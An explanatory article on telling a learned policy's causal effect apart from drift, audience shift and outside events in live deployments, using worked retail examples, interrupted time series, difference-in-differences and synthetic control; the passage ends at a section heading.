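# Did the learned policy cause the gain? Separating policy effects from drift and outside events in live deployments

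## What counts as a gain caused by the policy

A learned policy is a decision rule that software derives from data. It uses what an organisation knows about a user or case to choose an action, such as which advertisement to show, which driver to send or which patient to call first. Companies and hospitals usually adopt such a rule to replace an older, handwritten one, and they want to know whether the change helped. Answering that requires causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates the effects of an action from whatever else happened at the same time. This is hard in a live deployment because the users, the season and the competition keep changing while the new policy runs.

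The running example is an online shop that shows each visitor either 10% off or free delivery. Until the end of September, it follows a fixed baseline rule, which shows free delivery to returning customers and the discount to everyone else. On 1 October it switches to a learned policy, which uses past visits to estimate how likely each visitor is to buy under each offer and shows the offer with the higher estimate. The shop tracks conversion, the share of visitors who buy something.

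*Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) describes a US home-decor retailer that emails each customer a daily coupon for 10, 12, 15, 17 or 20% off. The learned policy estimates q(x, v), the probability that a customer with history x buys when offered discount v, and sends the discount that maximizes (1 − λv) × q(x, v). If λ = 1 and every purchase has the same list price, this is expected revenue. An employee adjusts λ each day to suit the promotion budget. In May and June 2024, the retailer randomly split more than 20 million customers between this policy and its older algorithm, which sorted customers into rough clusters. Revenue per user was 4.5% higher under the learned policy. If the retailer had instead switched everyone in May and compared revenue with April's, the difference would have combined the policy's effect with the effects of everything else that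 changed between the two months.

### The policy effect

Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, writes a policy as π(a|x), the probability of taking action a when the context is x. The value of the policy, V(π), is the average outcome when users arrive as they do, π picks their actions and they respond. Since arrivals and responses both change over time, the value needs a date as well. The policy effect for October is then

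V(learned, October) − V(baseline, October).

Both results are for the same October, with the same weather and the same rival shops. Statisticians call them potential outcomes. One would follow if the learned policy served everyone that month, and the other if the baseline did. The shop observes only one of them. Johari, Peng and Xing (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator*, use the name "global average treatment effect" for this difference between treating everyone and treating no one over a fixed period.

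*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024), a paper on marketing experiments at Amazon, applies the same idea to counts. It calculates how much reward one version of a message would have collected if it had received all the traffic, by multiplying the version's success rate on each day by that day's total number of visitors and adding up the results. Busier days therefore count for more, regardless of how many visitors saw that version.

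Now the arithmetic. The baseline converts 10.0% of visitors in September and the learned policy converts 12.0% in October. Suppose that the baseline, left in place, would have reached 11.5% in October. The rise then splits into two parts:

12.0 − 10.0 = (12.0 − 11.5) + (11.5 − 10.0) = 0.5 + 1.5.

The policy caused 0.5 percentage points of the gain, and the environment caused the other 1.5. If the shop had 100,000 visitors in October, the policy brought in 500 extra orders, but with a before-and-after comparison we would wrongly attribute 2,000 to it.

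The estimate of the policy's effect depends on the 11.5% baseline, which nobody observed. If the baseline were actually 12.3%, the policy would have lowered conversion by 0.3 points despite the same 2-point rise. If a bad October had lowered the baseline to 9.0%, a 9.5% conversion rate would look like a failure even though the policy had added half a point. Methods for evaluating a deployed policy differ mainly in how they estimate this baseline.

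There is also reason to expect the policy's part to be small. As Jeunen points out, a visitor to whom both policies would show the same offer contributes nothing to the difference between them, and most updates to live systems are incremental, so the old and new policies agree on many choices. If the shop's two policies disagree about one visitor in five, conversion among those visitors has to rise by 2.5 points to produce the whole half-point gain, whereas a change in the season affects every visitor.

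### Changes from outside

Drift is any change over time in who arrives or how they respond. Xiong, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits*, list its sources on a commercial website: user populations that change from hour to hour, preferences that vary over the year, slower pages after a change elsewhere on the platform, site-wide sales, competitors, and the wider economy. They add that experimenters often cannot observe these things, let alone correct for them. In the Amazon experiments, Fiez and colleagues found that the performance of every version typically swung widely from day to day, with trends and cycles that followed no consistent pattern across experiments.

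The most familiar source of gains the policy did not cause is traffic that follows a cycle or a trend. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that on Cyber Monday, the online sales day after Thanksgiving, US sales of personal hygiene products ran 320% above their average October level and household cleaning items 129% above. A soap seller that launched a learned policy in the last week of November would have seen a large improvement whatever the policy did. Total spending was also 9.5% higher than on the previous year's Cyber Monday, so there is a trend as well as a cycle. Cycles can also be as short as a day. *A/B/n Testing with Control in the Presence of Subpopulations* (2021) plots click-through on a real web page in six-hour blocks over 12 days and finds a strong pattern within each day, which it attributes to global traffic.

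A change in the mix of users, or audience shift, is harder to spot, because each kind of user may behave exactly as before. NEXT's *Results for the Half Year Ending July 2025* (2025) show that online spending per customer at the British clothing retailer rose 4% among UK customers who buy on a NEXT credit account and 5% among those who pay by other means, but only 2% across all UK customers. Those who pay by other means spend far less per head (£108 against £296), and their number grew faster (12% against 4%), which held down the overall average.

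A change in the mix of visitors can also make a new policy look better than it is. Adobe reports that visitors who reached US retail sites from AI chat services and browsers on Cyber Monday 2026 converted 72% better than other visitors, and that their traffic had grown 91% in a year. Suppose the example shop converts 10.0% of its ordinary visitors and 17.2% of its AI-referred visitors. If the AI-referred share of visits goes from 10% to 20%, overall conversion rises from 10.7% to 11.4% without anyone changing their behaviour. That rise is larger than the whole policy effect in the example.

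Adobe's *U.S. retailers see surge in AI traffic* reports that AI-referred visitors converted 38% less often than other visitors in March 2025 and 42% more often in March 2026. This looks like outcome drift, where the same kind of user responds differently to the same thing, and Adobe names growing trust in AI tools as one cause. But the people who shopped through a chatbot in 2025 probably differed from those who did so a year later, so some of the reversal may be an audience shift within the group labeled "AI-referred". How much of the reversal counts as drift and how much as audience shift depends on how finely a shop can sort its visitors.

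One-off events can also cause a gain. The BBC's *Next continues to profit after M&S cyber-attack boost* reports that a cyber-attack in April 2025 forced the retailer M&S to suspend online orders, and that its fashion range did not return to home delivery until June. NEXT's UK online full-price sales grew 9.2% in the half-year to July. NEXT called this performance "somewhat flattered by disruption at a major competitor" and forecast growth of 3.6% for the following half. If NEXT had introduced a learned policy that May, its own records would have shown the jump in sales but not the cause. The disruption probably changed the mix of customers too, since NEXT believes it led to the unusual growth in non-credit customers.

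Comparing a month with the same month a year earlier removes seasonal effects, but the result also depends on anything unusual that happened the year before. *Next raises profit outlook again as warm weather boosts summer sales* (Davey, 2026) reports that NEXT had expected growth to slow to 4.0% in the second quarter of 2026 because the same quarter a year earlier was so strong. The weather was warm, and growth was 9.2%.

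### Changes that the policy causes

Some changes after a launch are caused by the deployed system rather than by drift. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, separate environmental changes outside a system's control, such as seasons and market shifts, from changes that its own actions induce. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, each match between a driver and a rider moves the driver, which changes the matches that are possible next.

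Johari and colleagues use a model that makes the distinction exact. The probabilities for the system's next state (which drivers are free, for example) depend on the time t and the treatment z. Changes due to t would have happened under either policy, so they cancel out of the policy effect unless they help one policy more than the other. The effect includes every change due to z, even one that takes weeks to appear.

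Much of a policy's effect can be delayed, as discounts show. In *The long-term and spillover effects of price promotions on retailing platforms*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2020) report a randomised experiment on Alibaba with more than 100 million customers, some of whom received discounts on products already in their shopping carts. The programme doubled same-day sales of the promoted products. Over the month after it ended, customers who had been eligible for discounts viewed more products and bought more often. They also put a larger share of the products they viewed into their carts, possibly hoping for another discount, and paid lower prices. A shop would judge such a programme differently after a month than after a day, so a claim about a policy effect has to state the period it covers.

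Baek and colleagues found something similar among customers who received random coupons: the better a customer's best discount in recent days, the less likely the customer was to buy. If the example shop's learned policy offers large discounts in early October, it causes part of any slump in late October. An analyst who attributed the slump to a weak market and corrected for it would make the policy look better than it was. It is just as easy to understate the policy's benefit. If the policy leads people to browse more, comparing only visitors who browsed for the same length of time leaves out some of that benefit.

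### The statistical terms

In the shop's before-and-after comparison, every September visitor was shown the baseline and every October visitor was shown the learned policy. The comparison is confounded because another factor, the month, changes along with the choice of policy and also affects the outcome.

Randomisation breaks the link by letting chance decide which policy each visitor gets. An A/B test does this with both versions running at once. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) borrows an illustration from the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1947 described a trial of two firearms: fire both at the same moment and the wind affects both shots equally. Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, state the benefit more formally. If the chance of assignment stays constant, the average outcome under one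 version is an unbiased estimate of what it would have achieved with all users over the whole test. (Changing the split midway can even reverse the ranking of the two.)

This guarantee depends on visitors not affecting one another. Interference occurs when one visitor's outcome depends on which policy other visitors received. For example, an offer to half the customers can empty the shelves for the rest. Carryover is the same problem across time, where an earlier period's policy affects later outcomes. Johari and colleagues give the example of a digital health platform, where the treatment of current patients changes clinicians' workload and therefore the care of later patients. They warn that ignoring this dependence can produce an error as large as the effect itself.

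Propensity is the probability that the running policy would choose the action it took. Analysts use it to reweight records. If a visitor had a 10% chance of seeing free delivery and saw it, that visitor's purchase counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar visitors who saw something else. Xiong and colleagues note that this method requires every action to have some chance of selection, and that small chances make the estimate noisy.

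A confidence interval expresses that noise as a range. A procedure for 95% intervals captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. If each policy gets 100,000 visitors in October and the conversion rates are 12.0% and 11.5%, the interval for the difference is about 0.2 to 0.8 points. With 10,000 visitors each, it is −0.4 to 1.4 points, and the shop cannot tell whether the policy helped. The interval accounts only for chance variation. For the September-to-October comparison, again with 100,000 visitors a month, the same formula gives roughly 1.7 to 2.3 points, which excludes the true effect of 0.5 points, and more traffic would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

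### Three questions about one policy

The policy effect measures only whether the learned policy beat the baseline in one past period, a particular October.

Any claim that the policy will keep winning is a forecast. Experimenters usually believe that a version that did better over a substantial period, such as a couple of weeks, will probably continue to do so, though Qin and Russo acknowledge that this reasoning is subtle. Fiez and colleagues offer some support, since the gaps between versions in their data were much more stable than each version's own results. The assumption is riskier for discounts, because customers get used to them. The gap can also widen without the learned policy improving, if the fixed baseline becomes outdated.

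A policy may keep updating after launch, and the shop may ask whether that continued learning added anything. Answering this requires comparing the live policy with a frozen snapshot, a copy that stopped updating on a fixed date, rather than with the baseline. If a snapshot from 1 October would have converted 11.9% of October's visitors, then 0.4 points of the half-point gain came from the original fit and 0.1 points from learning since.

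Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed systems should keep learning as long as they receive a measurable reward. One example is Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that repeats a cycle of deployment and data collection every 1.5 to 2 hours. It achieved a 28% higher acceptance rate while showing 21% fewer suggestions. Another is Lyft's matching system, which updates itself from live results and brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year. These are good results for the systems as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of continued learning because neither result comes from comparing the updating policy with a frozen copy over the same weeks.

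## Before-and-after comparisons corrected for trend and audience

The raw before-and-after comparison attributes the shop's whole 2-point rise to the learned policy. This is right only if the baseline would have had the same conversion rate in October as in September, which retailers can seldom count on. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), which describes systems developed at Adobe, treats trends and seasons as a permanent feature of marketing data.

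An analyst with only the shop's own records can still try to estimate how far the baseline would have moved. They can use a trend model to forecast the movement from earlier months, and an audience adjustment to estimate how much of it comes from a change in who visited.

### Forecasting the baseline from its own past

An interrupted time-series regression fits a line to the weeks before the launch and measures how far the later weeks depart from it. Let Y(t) be conversion in week t and T the launch week, and let D(t) equal 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The usual form is

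Y(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D(t) + β₃(t − T)D(t) + season(t) + error(t).

The level, β₀, is conversion at the start of the records, and the slope, β₁, is its weekly rise before launch. β₂ is the jump at launch. β₃ is the change in slope, so if conversion rose by 0.07 points a week before launch and 0.17 points a week after it, β₃ is 0.10. The seasonal terms add a fixed amount for each part of the year, so that the usual October rise isn't counted in the estimated jump. The estimated policy effect k weeks after launch is β₂ + β₃k.

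Suppose the shop has two years of records from before the launch, in which conversion rose about 0.3 points a month, plus a further 1.2 points from September to October. The regression then gives a baseline of 11.5% for October. If β₂ is 0.35 and β₃ is 0.10, the estimated effect is 0.35 points in the launch week and 0.65 points three weeks later, averaging 0.5 points over the four weeks. A policy that keeps learning could produce a positive β₃, but so could a market that had started growing faster.

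The seasonal allowance is also uncertain, because two years of records contain only two Octobers. If one of them was a point too high for some forgotten reason, the allowance is about half a point too high, and the whole estimated effect disappears. Having more visitors per week would not fix this. The shop would need data from more Octobers, but the business may have changed a good deal since the earlier ones.

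Ordinary regression also tends to overstate its own precision, because a good week usually follows another good week and the errors are not independent. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, warn that static regressions fitted to such data give intervals that are too narrow. Their alternative, which Google released as the software package CausalImpact, lets the trend itself wander:

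level(t + 1) = level(t) + slope(t) + noise

slope(t + 1) = slope(t) + noise.

The observed outcome is this level plus a seasonal term, a weighted sum of control series and further noise. A control series is another measurement that moved with the outcome before the launch and that the launch could not affect, such as web searches for the industry's products or sales in a market that kept the old rule. The analyst can supply dozens of candidates. The model initially assumes that most of their weights are exactly zero, and it averages over many combinations of candidates instead of relying on one.

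The software fits the model to data from before the launch. It then simulates thousands of versions of the period after the launch as if the launch had not happened, using the control series' actual values from that period, and subtracts each version from the observed outcome. The middle 95% of those differences is the interval for the effect. The interval widens over time because a trend that changes unpredictably is harder to forecast further ahead. Adding up the daily differences gives a cumulative effect, which makes sense for orders but not for current subscribers, because the same subscriber would be counted again every day.

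In one advertising campaign, the method's estimate came within 5% of a randomised trial's, but the method is poor at detecting small effects. Brodersen and colleagues simulated 256 series for each of several effect sizes, with a year of data before the launch and six months after it. The method missed lifts of 1% or less about 90% of the time, though it detected a 25% lift in most cases. The shop's half-point gain on a baseline of 11.5% is a lift of about 4%, which the method could easily miss in data as noisy as the simulated series.

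The forecast also depends on the outcome and the control series keeping the same relationship after the launch. In a second simulation, Brodersen and colleagues tripled the variability of that relationship 90 days into the campaign, and the estimates became considerably less reliable. A shop that uses web searches as a control could have a similar problem if its customers start asking chatbots for product advice instead of searching. Searches would fall while sales held up, and the model would forecast too low a baseline.

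A control that the policy affects causes a different error. If the learned policy brings people back to the site more often, total visits rise. An analyst who used visits as a control series would then get too high a forecast and understate the policy's effect.

### Events on the launch date

Now suppose that a rival's website fails on 1 October, the day the shop launches its policy, and stays down all month. Call the policy effect P and the effect of the outage E. To keep the algebra short, let both be constant. Both begin in the same week, so the regression contains

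P × D(t) + E × D(t) = (P + E) × D(t).

The estimated jump is P + E, the policy's effect plus the outage's. An estimate of 0.5 points could mean that the policy added 0.5 and the outage had no effect, that the policy had no effect and the outage added 0.5, or that the policy lost 0.5 and the outage added 1.0. CausalImpact also can't distinguish these cases, because it forecasts an October with neither the launch nor the outage. No other model of a single series can, since the two effects never appear separately.

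A control series can correct for an outside event only if the event affects the series too. Brodersen and colleagues analysed an advertising campaign in which clicks to the advertiser's website spiked two weeks before the advertisements began. The spike appeared both in regions that were about to get the advertisements and in regions that were not, so the campaign did not cause it. A model that used industry-wide searches as its controls failed to predict the spike. If the spike had come two weeks later, that model would have counted it as part of the campaign's effect.

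If the outside event ends while the policy stays in place, later data can help separate their effects. For example, if NEXT had launched a learned policy on the day M&S suspended online orders, and the gain had vanished when M&S resumed home delivery, that would have been evidence that the outage caused the gain. A lasting gain would have been weaker evidence for the policy, because some shoppers who switched to NEXT during the outage may have stayed.

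Many coinciding events come from inside the company. Teams often release a new policy together with a faster page or a redesigned checkout, and all of these share the same D(t). Someone has to check the release notes for what else changed that week.

Analysts can check the forecasting model with a placebo launch date. They pick a past date on which nothing launched and run the same analysis as if the policy had started then, using only data from before the real launch. The estimated effect should be close to zero. Brodersen and colleagues suggest using such a "hypothetical intervention" for planning, since the width of the resulting interval shows how large a real effect would have to be to be detectable.

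With two years of records, the shop could try the first day of each month in the second year as false launch dates. If four of the twelve produced an apparent effect of half a point or more in either direction, the real estimate of half a point would be unremarkable. If none came near it, the estimate would be more credible. The previous 1 October is especially informative, because a false jump there would suggest that the seasonal terms are wrong. But none of the false dates coincided with a rival's outage, so the shop could pass all twelve checks even if the outage caused the entire estimated gain.

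### Adjusting for who visited

A trend model of total conversion ignores who the visitors were, which can matter more than the trend. Take another pair of months, with the launch between them:

| Visitors | Share before | Conversion before | Share after | Conversion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 80% | 12% | 60% | 13% |
| New | 20% | 4% | 40% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 10.4% | 100% | 9.8% |

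Both groups gained a full point, yet the total fell by 0.6 points, because new visitors buy less and their share doubled. To separate the two changes, apply the old conversion rates to the new mix:

0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 4% = 8.8%.

The audience shift therefore accounts for 8.8 − 10.4 = −1.6 points, and the change within groups accounts for 9.8 − 8.8 = +1.0 point.

Reweighting individual records gives the same answer. Each returning visitor from the first month gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each new visitor a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, so that the first month's mix matches the second's. The first month's weighted conversion rate is again 8.8%.

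It is tempting to call the +1.0 the policy effect. But the baseline might also have done better with the same kinds of visitor in the second month. If it would have converted 12.8% of returning and 4.8% of new visitors, then 0.8 points are outcome drift and the policy added only 0.2. If it would have reached 13.5% and 5.5%, the policy cost the shop half a point. The full split is

change after launch = audience shift + outcome drift + policy effect,

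and the adjustment measures only the first term. The other two remain added together, just as P and E were.

Sometimes the policy also causes part of the first term, the audience shift. If word spreads that the shop now offers new customers a better deal, more of them will come. They lower the average, but they also bring orders that the shop would not otherwise have had, and removing the audience shift removes their contribution. The policy can also change which group a visitor belongs to, because a new visitor who likes the offer and comes back next week counts as returning. Grouping people by something that the launch cannot alter, such as whether they had bought before that date, prevents this relabeling, but the correction still removes the contribution of the visitors whom the offer attracted.

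The split can also depend on the order of the calculation. The order does not matter in the table because both groups gained the same amount. But suppose returning visitors went from 12% to 14% and new visitors stayed at 4%. Changing the audience mix first gives −1.6 points for audience and +1.2 within groups. Changing the conversion rates first gives −2.0 for audience and +1.6 within groups. Both pairs add up to the true change of −0.4, and the records give no basis for choosing between them.

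### Splitting by many characteristics at once

Two groups are easy to reweight by hand, but with dozens of characteristics, most combinations contain too few people. In *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) address this problem for business questions such as why a manufacturer's net sales rose between two years. One way to get the weights is to train a classifier to predict which period a record comes from. If the two periods have the same number of records, the weight is the odds that the record is from the later one. In the table's example, a returning visitor has a 43% chance of coming from the second month, so the weight is 0.43/0.57, or 0.75 again.

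The other approach is to use regression to estimate how outcomes depended on characteristics in the first period, then apply that relationship to the people in the second. Economists have long used a simpler version, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues combine regression with weighting, so the estimate for each step of the split is right in large samples if either the regression or the weights are right.

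One test of the method used US census data in which women earned $7.91 an hour less than men. Differences in education and in occupation had effects of similar size in opposite directions, and most of the gap remained after accounting for both. The remainder could reflect work experience, which the data lacked, or discrimination, among other things. A shop's within-group change is likewise what remains after accounting for recorded characteristics. To interpret the split causally, the analyst must also know which characteristics influence which others, and must assume that no unrecorded factor both differs between the periods and affects the characteristics and the outcome.

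Most related work in machine learning tries to explain why a prediction model does well on the data used to build it and worse elsewhere. These papers call an audience shift a covariate shift, and outcome drift a concept or outcome shift. Since the model is the same in both places, its loss of accuracy must come from differences in the data. In the shop's comparison, however, the policy and the month both changed. If the shop used these methods on its conversion rate, any policy effect would be counted as outcome drift.

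Even without a change of policy, that term can mislead. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model in West Virginia to predict who has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. They split the loss by way of a shared population, weighted towards the kinds of people common in both states:

- moving from West Virginia's people to the shared population, with West Virginia's outcomes, cost 0.8 points
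- switching to Maryland's outcomes within the shared population cost 6.3 points
- moving from the shared population to Maryland's people, with Maryland's outcomes, cost 1.4 points.

The middle term reflects a difference in who lives in the two states. It showed up as outcome drift, as if the same kind of person fared differently in each state, because Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the data. Marylanders tend to have more education, which affects employment. When Cai and colleagues added education and retrained the model, still on West Virginians, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. If a shop's records had a similar gap, an unrecorded audience shift would be counted in its within-group change, and the shop could easily credit the policy for it. For example, shoppers who moved to NEXT because M&S was offline might look like any other new customers in NEXT's data.

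In the same paper, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost about 17 points of accuracy in the general population. Nearly all of the loss was in the third term, which covers kinds of people that are rare or absent in the training data. Reweighting cannot correct for people who have no counterpart in the earlier records. If hardly anyone reached the shop through a chatbot before the launch, the shop's earlier records contain almost no evidence of how the baseline would have served visitors who arrive that way.

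Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, address the problem of order with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each change's effect over every order in which the changes could have happened. In the example with returning visitors at 14%, it gives −1.8 points for audience and +1.4 within groups. They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on Midwestern hospitals and applied to Southern ones. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew that age ought to matter. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in prediction error to age, and training on additional older patients then cut the increase by 36.6%. On tumour images from five hospitals, it attributed most of the lost accuracy to differences in the images, not to a different relationship between image and diagnosis.

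These attributions require the analyst to supply a causal diagram in which every variable is observed. Zhang and colleagues describe two cases in which a model loses the same amount of performance but the correct attribution is reversed. In the first, the shift begins in the inputs, which affect the outcome; in the second, it begins in the outcome, which affects the inputs. Averaging over orders determines how to divide the loss, but not which causal diagram is correct.

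A change in measured performance can also come from how the data were recorded, rather than from drift or the policy. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) found this in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* when they moved a hospital-readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but in a subgroup with about 42% of the patients it fell by 15.4%. Their tests identified the number of emergency visits as the leading explanation for both audience shift and outcome drift, but the two hospitals had extracted that number from their records differently. After the researchers fixed the extraction, the audience shift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. A company that installs new tracking software along with its learned policy runs the same risk, because a changed definition of "returning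 visitor" looks like a changed audience.

Other recent methods try to narrow down the source of the unexplained part. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) attributes the performance loss from outcome drift to a small number of characteristics. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) covers credit-scoring models that have become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. The analyst tests whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the deterioration, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to the model itself. This last step is only as reliable as the earlier tests, because the effect of a missing characteristic, like education in the Maryland example, would be attributed to the model.

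*TRACE* (2026) comes closer to the shop's problem because it has a separate term for replacing one model with another. It bounds the difference in error between an old and a new model on the original population, with further terms for covariate shift and for how much worse each model does on new cases than on its training data. Analysts can make this comparison for predictions because they can run both models on the same cases with known answers. With an offer policy, the shop has no record of what a visitor who saw free delivery would have done with 10% off.

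### The same discount eleven months apart

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments at *The Boston Globe* that illustrate both kinds of shift. Both tested offers meant to keep digital subscribers from cancelling. The first, in August 2018, sampled about 45,000 subscribers and cut the price for 806 of them from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The second, in July 2019, included about 95,000 subscribers and tried six offers, including the same eight weeks at $4.99. Both experiments assigned offers partly at random, so a general rise or fall in cancellations between the two years would not by itself change the estimated effect of the discount.

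Subscribers in the two experiments looked similar in their account activity and in what they read. The effect of the shared discount looked less stable. The confidence intervals overlapped in most months after the offer, but the estimates for months 1 and 6 were quite different. Yang and colleagues took this as evidence of outcome drift and used only the second experiment to choose offers for future subscribers. Adjusting for the recorded audience characteristics would have changed little, so the difference between the two years would have remained.

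Their reading is plausible but not the only one. In 2018 the newspaper applied the discount automatically, whereas in 2019 subscribers had to click a button in an email to get it, so some who received the second offer probably never paid the lower price. The estimates also describe the effect on subscribers who got the offer. In the first experiment, subscribers with a high predicted risk of cancelling were more likely to get it, while in the second a policy learned from the first determined who did. The groups that received the discount could therefore differ even if the full samples matched closely.

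## Comparisons with places or products that kept the old rule

When a rival's website fails on the day the shop launches its learned policy, the shop cannot separate the two effects using only records from places that got the policy. It may be able to if it also has records from a place that kept the baseline. Suppose the shop launches on 1 October only in the north of the country. Conversion there rises from 10.0% in September to 12.0% in October, while in the south, still on the baseline, it rises from 9.0% to 10.5%. If the outage and the season moved both regions equally, the north would have gained 1.5 percentage points without the policy, and the policy added the other 0.5.

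This calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (north after − north before) − (south after − south before)

= (12.0 − 10.0) − (10.5 − 9.0) = 0.5 points.

In the notation used earlier for the outage, the north changes by P + E and the south by E, so subtracting the south's change from the north's leaves P. The south's lower starting rate doesn't affect the result either, because the calculation compares each region with its own past. Comparing the two regions in October alone would have put the effect at 1.5 points.

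With many regions and months, analysts usually get the same kind of estimate from a regression:

Y(i, t) = α(i) + β(t) + τW(i, t) + error(i, t).

Here α(i) is the usual level of region i, and β(t) is the movement that all regions share in month t. W(i, t) equals 1 when region i has the learned policy in month t and 0 otherwise, and τ is the estimated effect.

The subtraction adds noise because the estimate now includes chance variation in the south as well. With 100,000 visitors per region per month, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 points. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Canadian study that shows how much this noise can matter. The study evaluated CHARTwatch, a learned system that warns hospital staff when a patient is deteriorating. An adjusted before-and-after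 comparison put the risk of death outside palliative care at 0.74 times its earlier level. Difference-in-differences, using wards without the alerts, gave a similar 0.79, but its interval ran from 0.50 to 1.24, which is consistent with the alerts halving the risk of death or raising it by about a quarter.

### The parallel-trends assumption

The estimate of 0.5 is right only if conversion in the north would have risen by 1.5 points under the baseline, as it did in the south. This is the parallel-trends assumption. No data can confirm it directly, because the north did not use the baseline in October.

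The estimate also depends on whether changes are measured in points or in percentage terms. The south's rate rose from 9.0% to 10.5%, an increase of 1.5 points, or one-sixth of its starting rate. If the north's rate would also have risen by one-sixth without the policy, it would have reached 11.7%, and the policy added only 0.3 points. Trends parallel in points are generally not parallel in percentage terms when the regions start at different levels.

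A more common problem is that the launch region was not chosen at random. Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, point out that policy changes are often not random across either places or times. A manager might launch in the north because sales there look promising. If conversion in the north was already growing by 0.3 points a month more than in the south, then 0.3 of the estimated 0.5 points would have come without the policy. Launching in a struggling region can also inflate the estimate, because a region that has just had an unusually bad month tends to recover.

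Analysts therefore plot both groups for several periods before the launch and check that they moved together. In another evaluation in the review by Kosmidis and colleagues, 94 US nursing homes used records software with a learned alert feature and 124 used the same software without it. Sixteen of 18 quality measures improved more in the homes with the feature, but only 11 of those 16 met the study's parallel-trends criterion. Even for those 11, the check covers only the period before the launch, so it could miss other changes made at the same time, such as a home hiring more nurses in the quarter it buys new software.

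The comparison can also fail because of interference, which occurs when the policy affects the unswitched group. Suppose the learned policy creates no new orders, but its offers lead 200 southern customers to order through the northern site. The north gains 200 orders and the south loses 200, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 400 extra orders.

Comparisons within a queue have a similar problem. Kosmidis and colleagues describe software that flagged urgent messages from patients so that nurses would read them first. Using low-scoring messages as the comparison, they estimated a median saving of 9 minutes during business hours and 21 minutes outside them. But moving one message up a queue pushes others down. If the low-scoring messages waited longer as a result, the estimate counts their delay as part of the saving.

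### Building a better comparison from several regions

Sometimes no single region follows the same path as the switched one, but a mixture does. Synthetic control looks for that mixture. The analyst gives each unswitched region a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the weights that minimise

Σₜ [north(t) − Σᵢ wᵢ × region i(t)]²

over the months before the launch. The same weighted mixture then supplies the missing baseline after it. Suppose the shop has two unswitched regions, the east and the west:

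| Conversion (%) | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (switched in October) | 9.6 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| East | 8.4 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| West | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| 25% east, 75% west | 9.6 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 11.5 |

The mixture matches the north exactly from July to September and reaches 11.5% in October, so the estimated effect is 0.5 points. Ordinary difference-in-differences, using a plain average of the two regions and all three earlier months as the "before" period, would have given about 0.7 points.

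A perfect fit over three months is weak evidence, though. With enough candidate regions and few enough months, some weighted average of the regions will fit by luck. And if the north converted better than every other region, no weighted average of those regions could match it.

Synthetic difference-in-differences relaxes that requirement. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) explains the relationship through the regression above: ordinary difference-in-differences has a separate level α(i) for each unit but no weights, and synthetic control has weights but no separate levels. The combined method has both. Arkhangelsky and colleagues compute it as follows:

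1. Choose weights for the unswitched regions so that their mixture runs parallel to the switched region before the launch. A constant gap is allowed. A penalty on large weights, scaled to the size of a typical one-period change, spreads the weight over more regions.
2. Choose weights for the earlier months, using only the unswitched regions, so that the weighted past predicts each region's average after the launch, again up to a constant gap.
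3. Run difference-in-differences with both sets of weights.

For a single switched region, the result is

[north after − Σₜ λₜ × north(t)] − Σᵢ wᵢ × [region i after − Σₜ λₜ × region i(t)],

where λₜ is the weight on earlier month t. Months that say little about the period after launch get little or no weight.

The choice of method can change the estimate greatly. Arkhangelsky and colleagues reanalysed California's 1989 rise in cigarette taxes, using 38 other states for comparison and data from 1970 to 2000. Ordinary difference-in-differences estimated that the tax cut annual sales by 27.4 packs per person (standard error 16.4), synthetic control by 19.8 (7.7), and their method, which combines the two, by 13.4 (7.6). The standard error measures the typical size of chance error. The largest estimate is suspect because sales in California and the other states were plainly not moving in parallel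 before 1989. Arkhangelsky and colleagues argue that their method is often more credible than synthetic control when the two disagree, but California had no randomised experiment to show which estimate was closer to the truth.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that the ride-hailing company DiDi also applied the method to a dispatch policy after full deployment. But weights fitted to pre-launch data can't correct for something that happens only in the switched region after the launch. If a large competitor closes its northern stores in October, every version of the calculation above counts the customers gained from those closures as an effect of the learned policy.

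### Learned prices on Tmall

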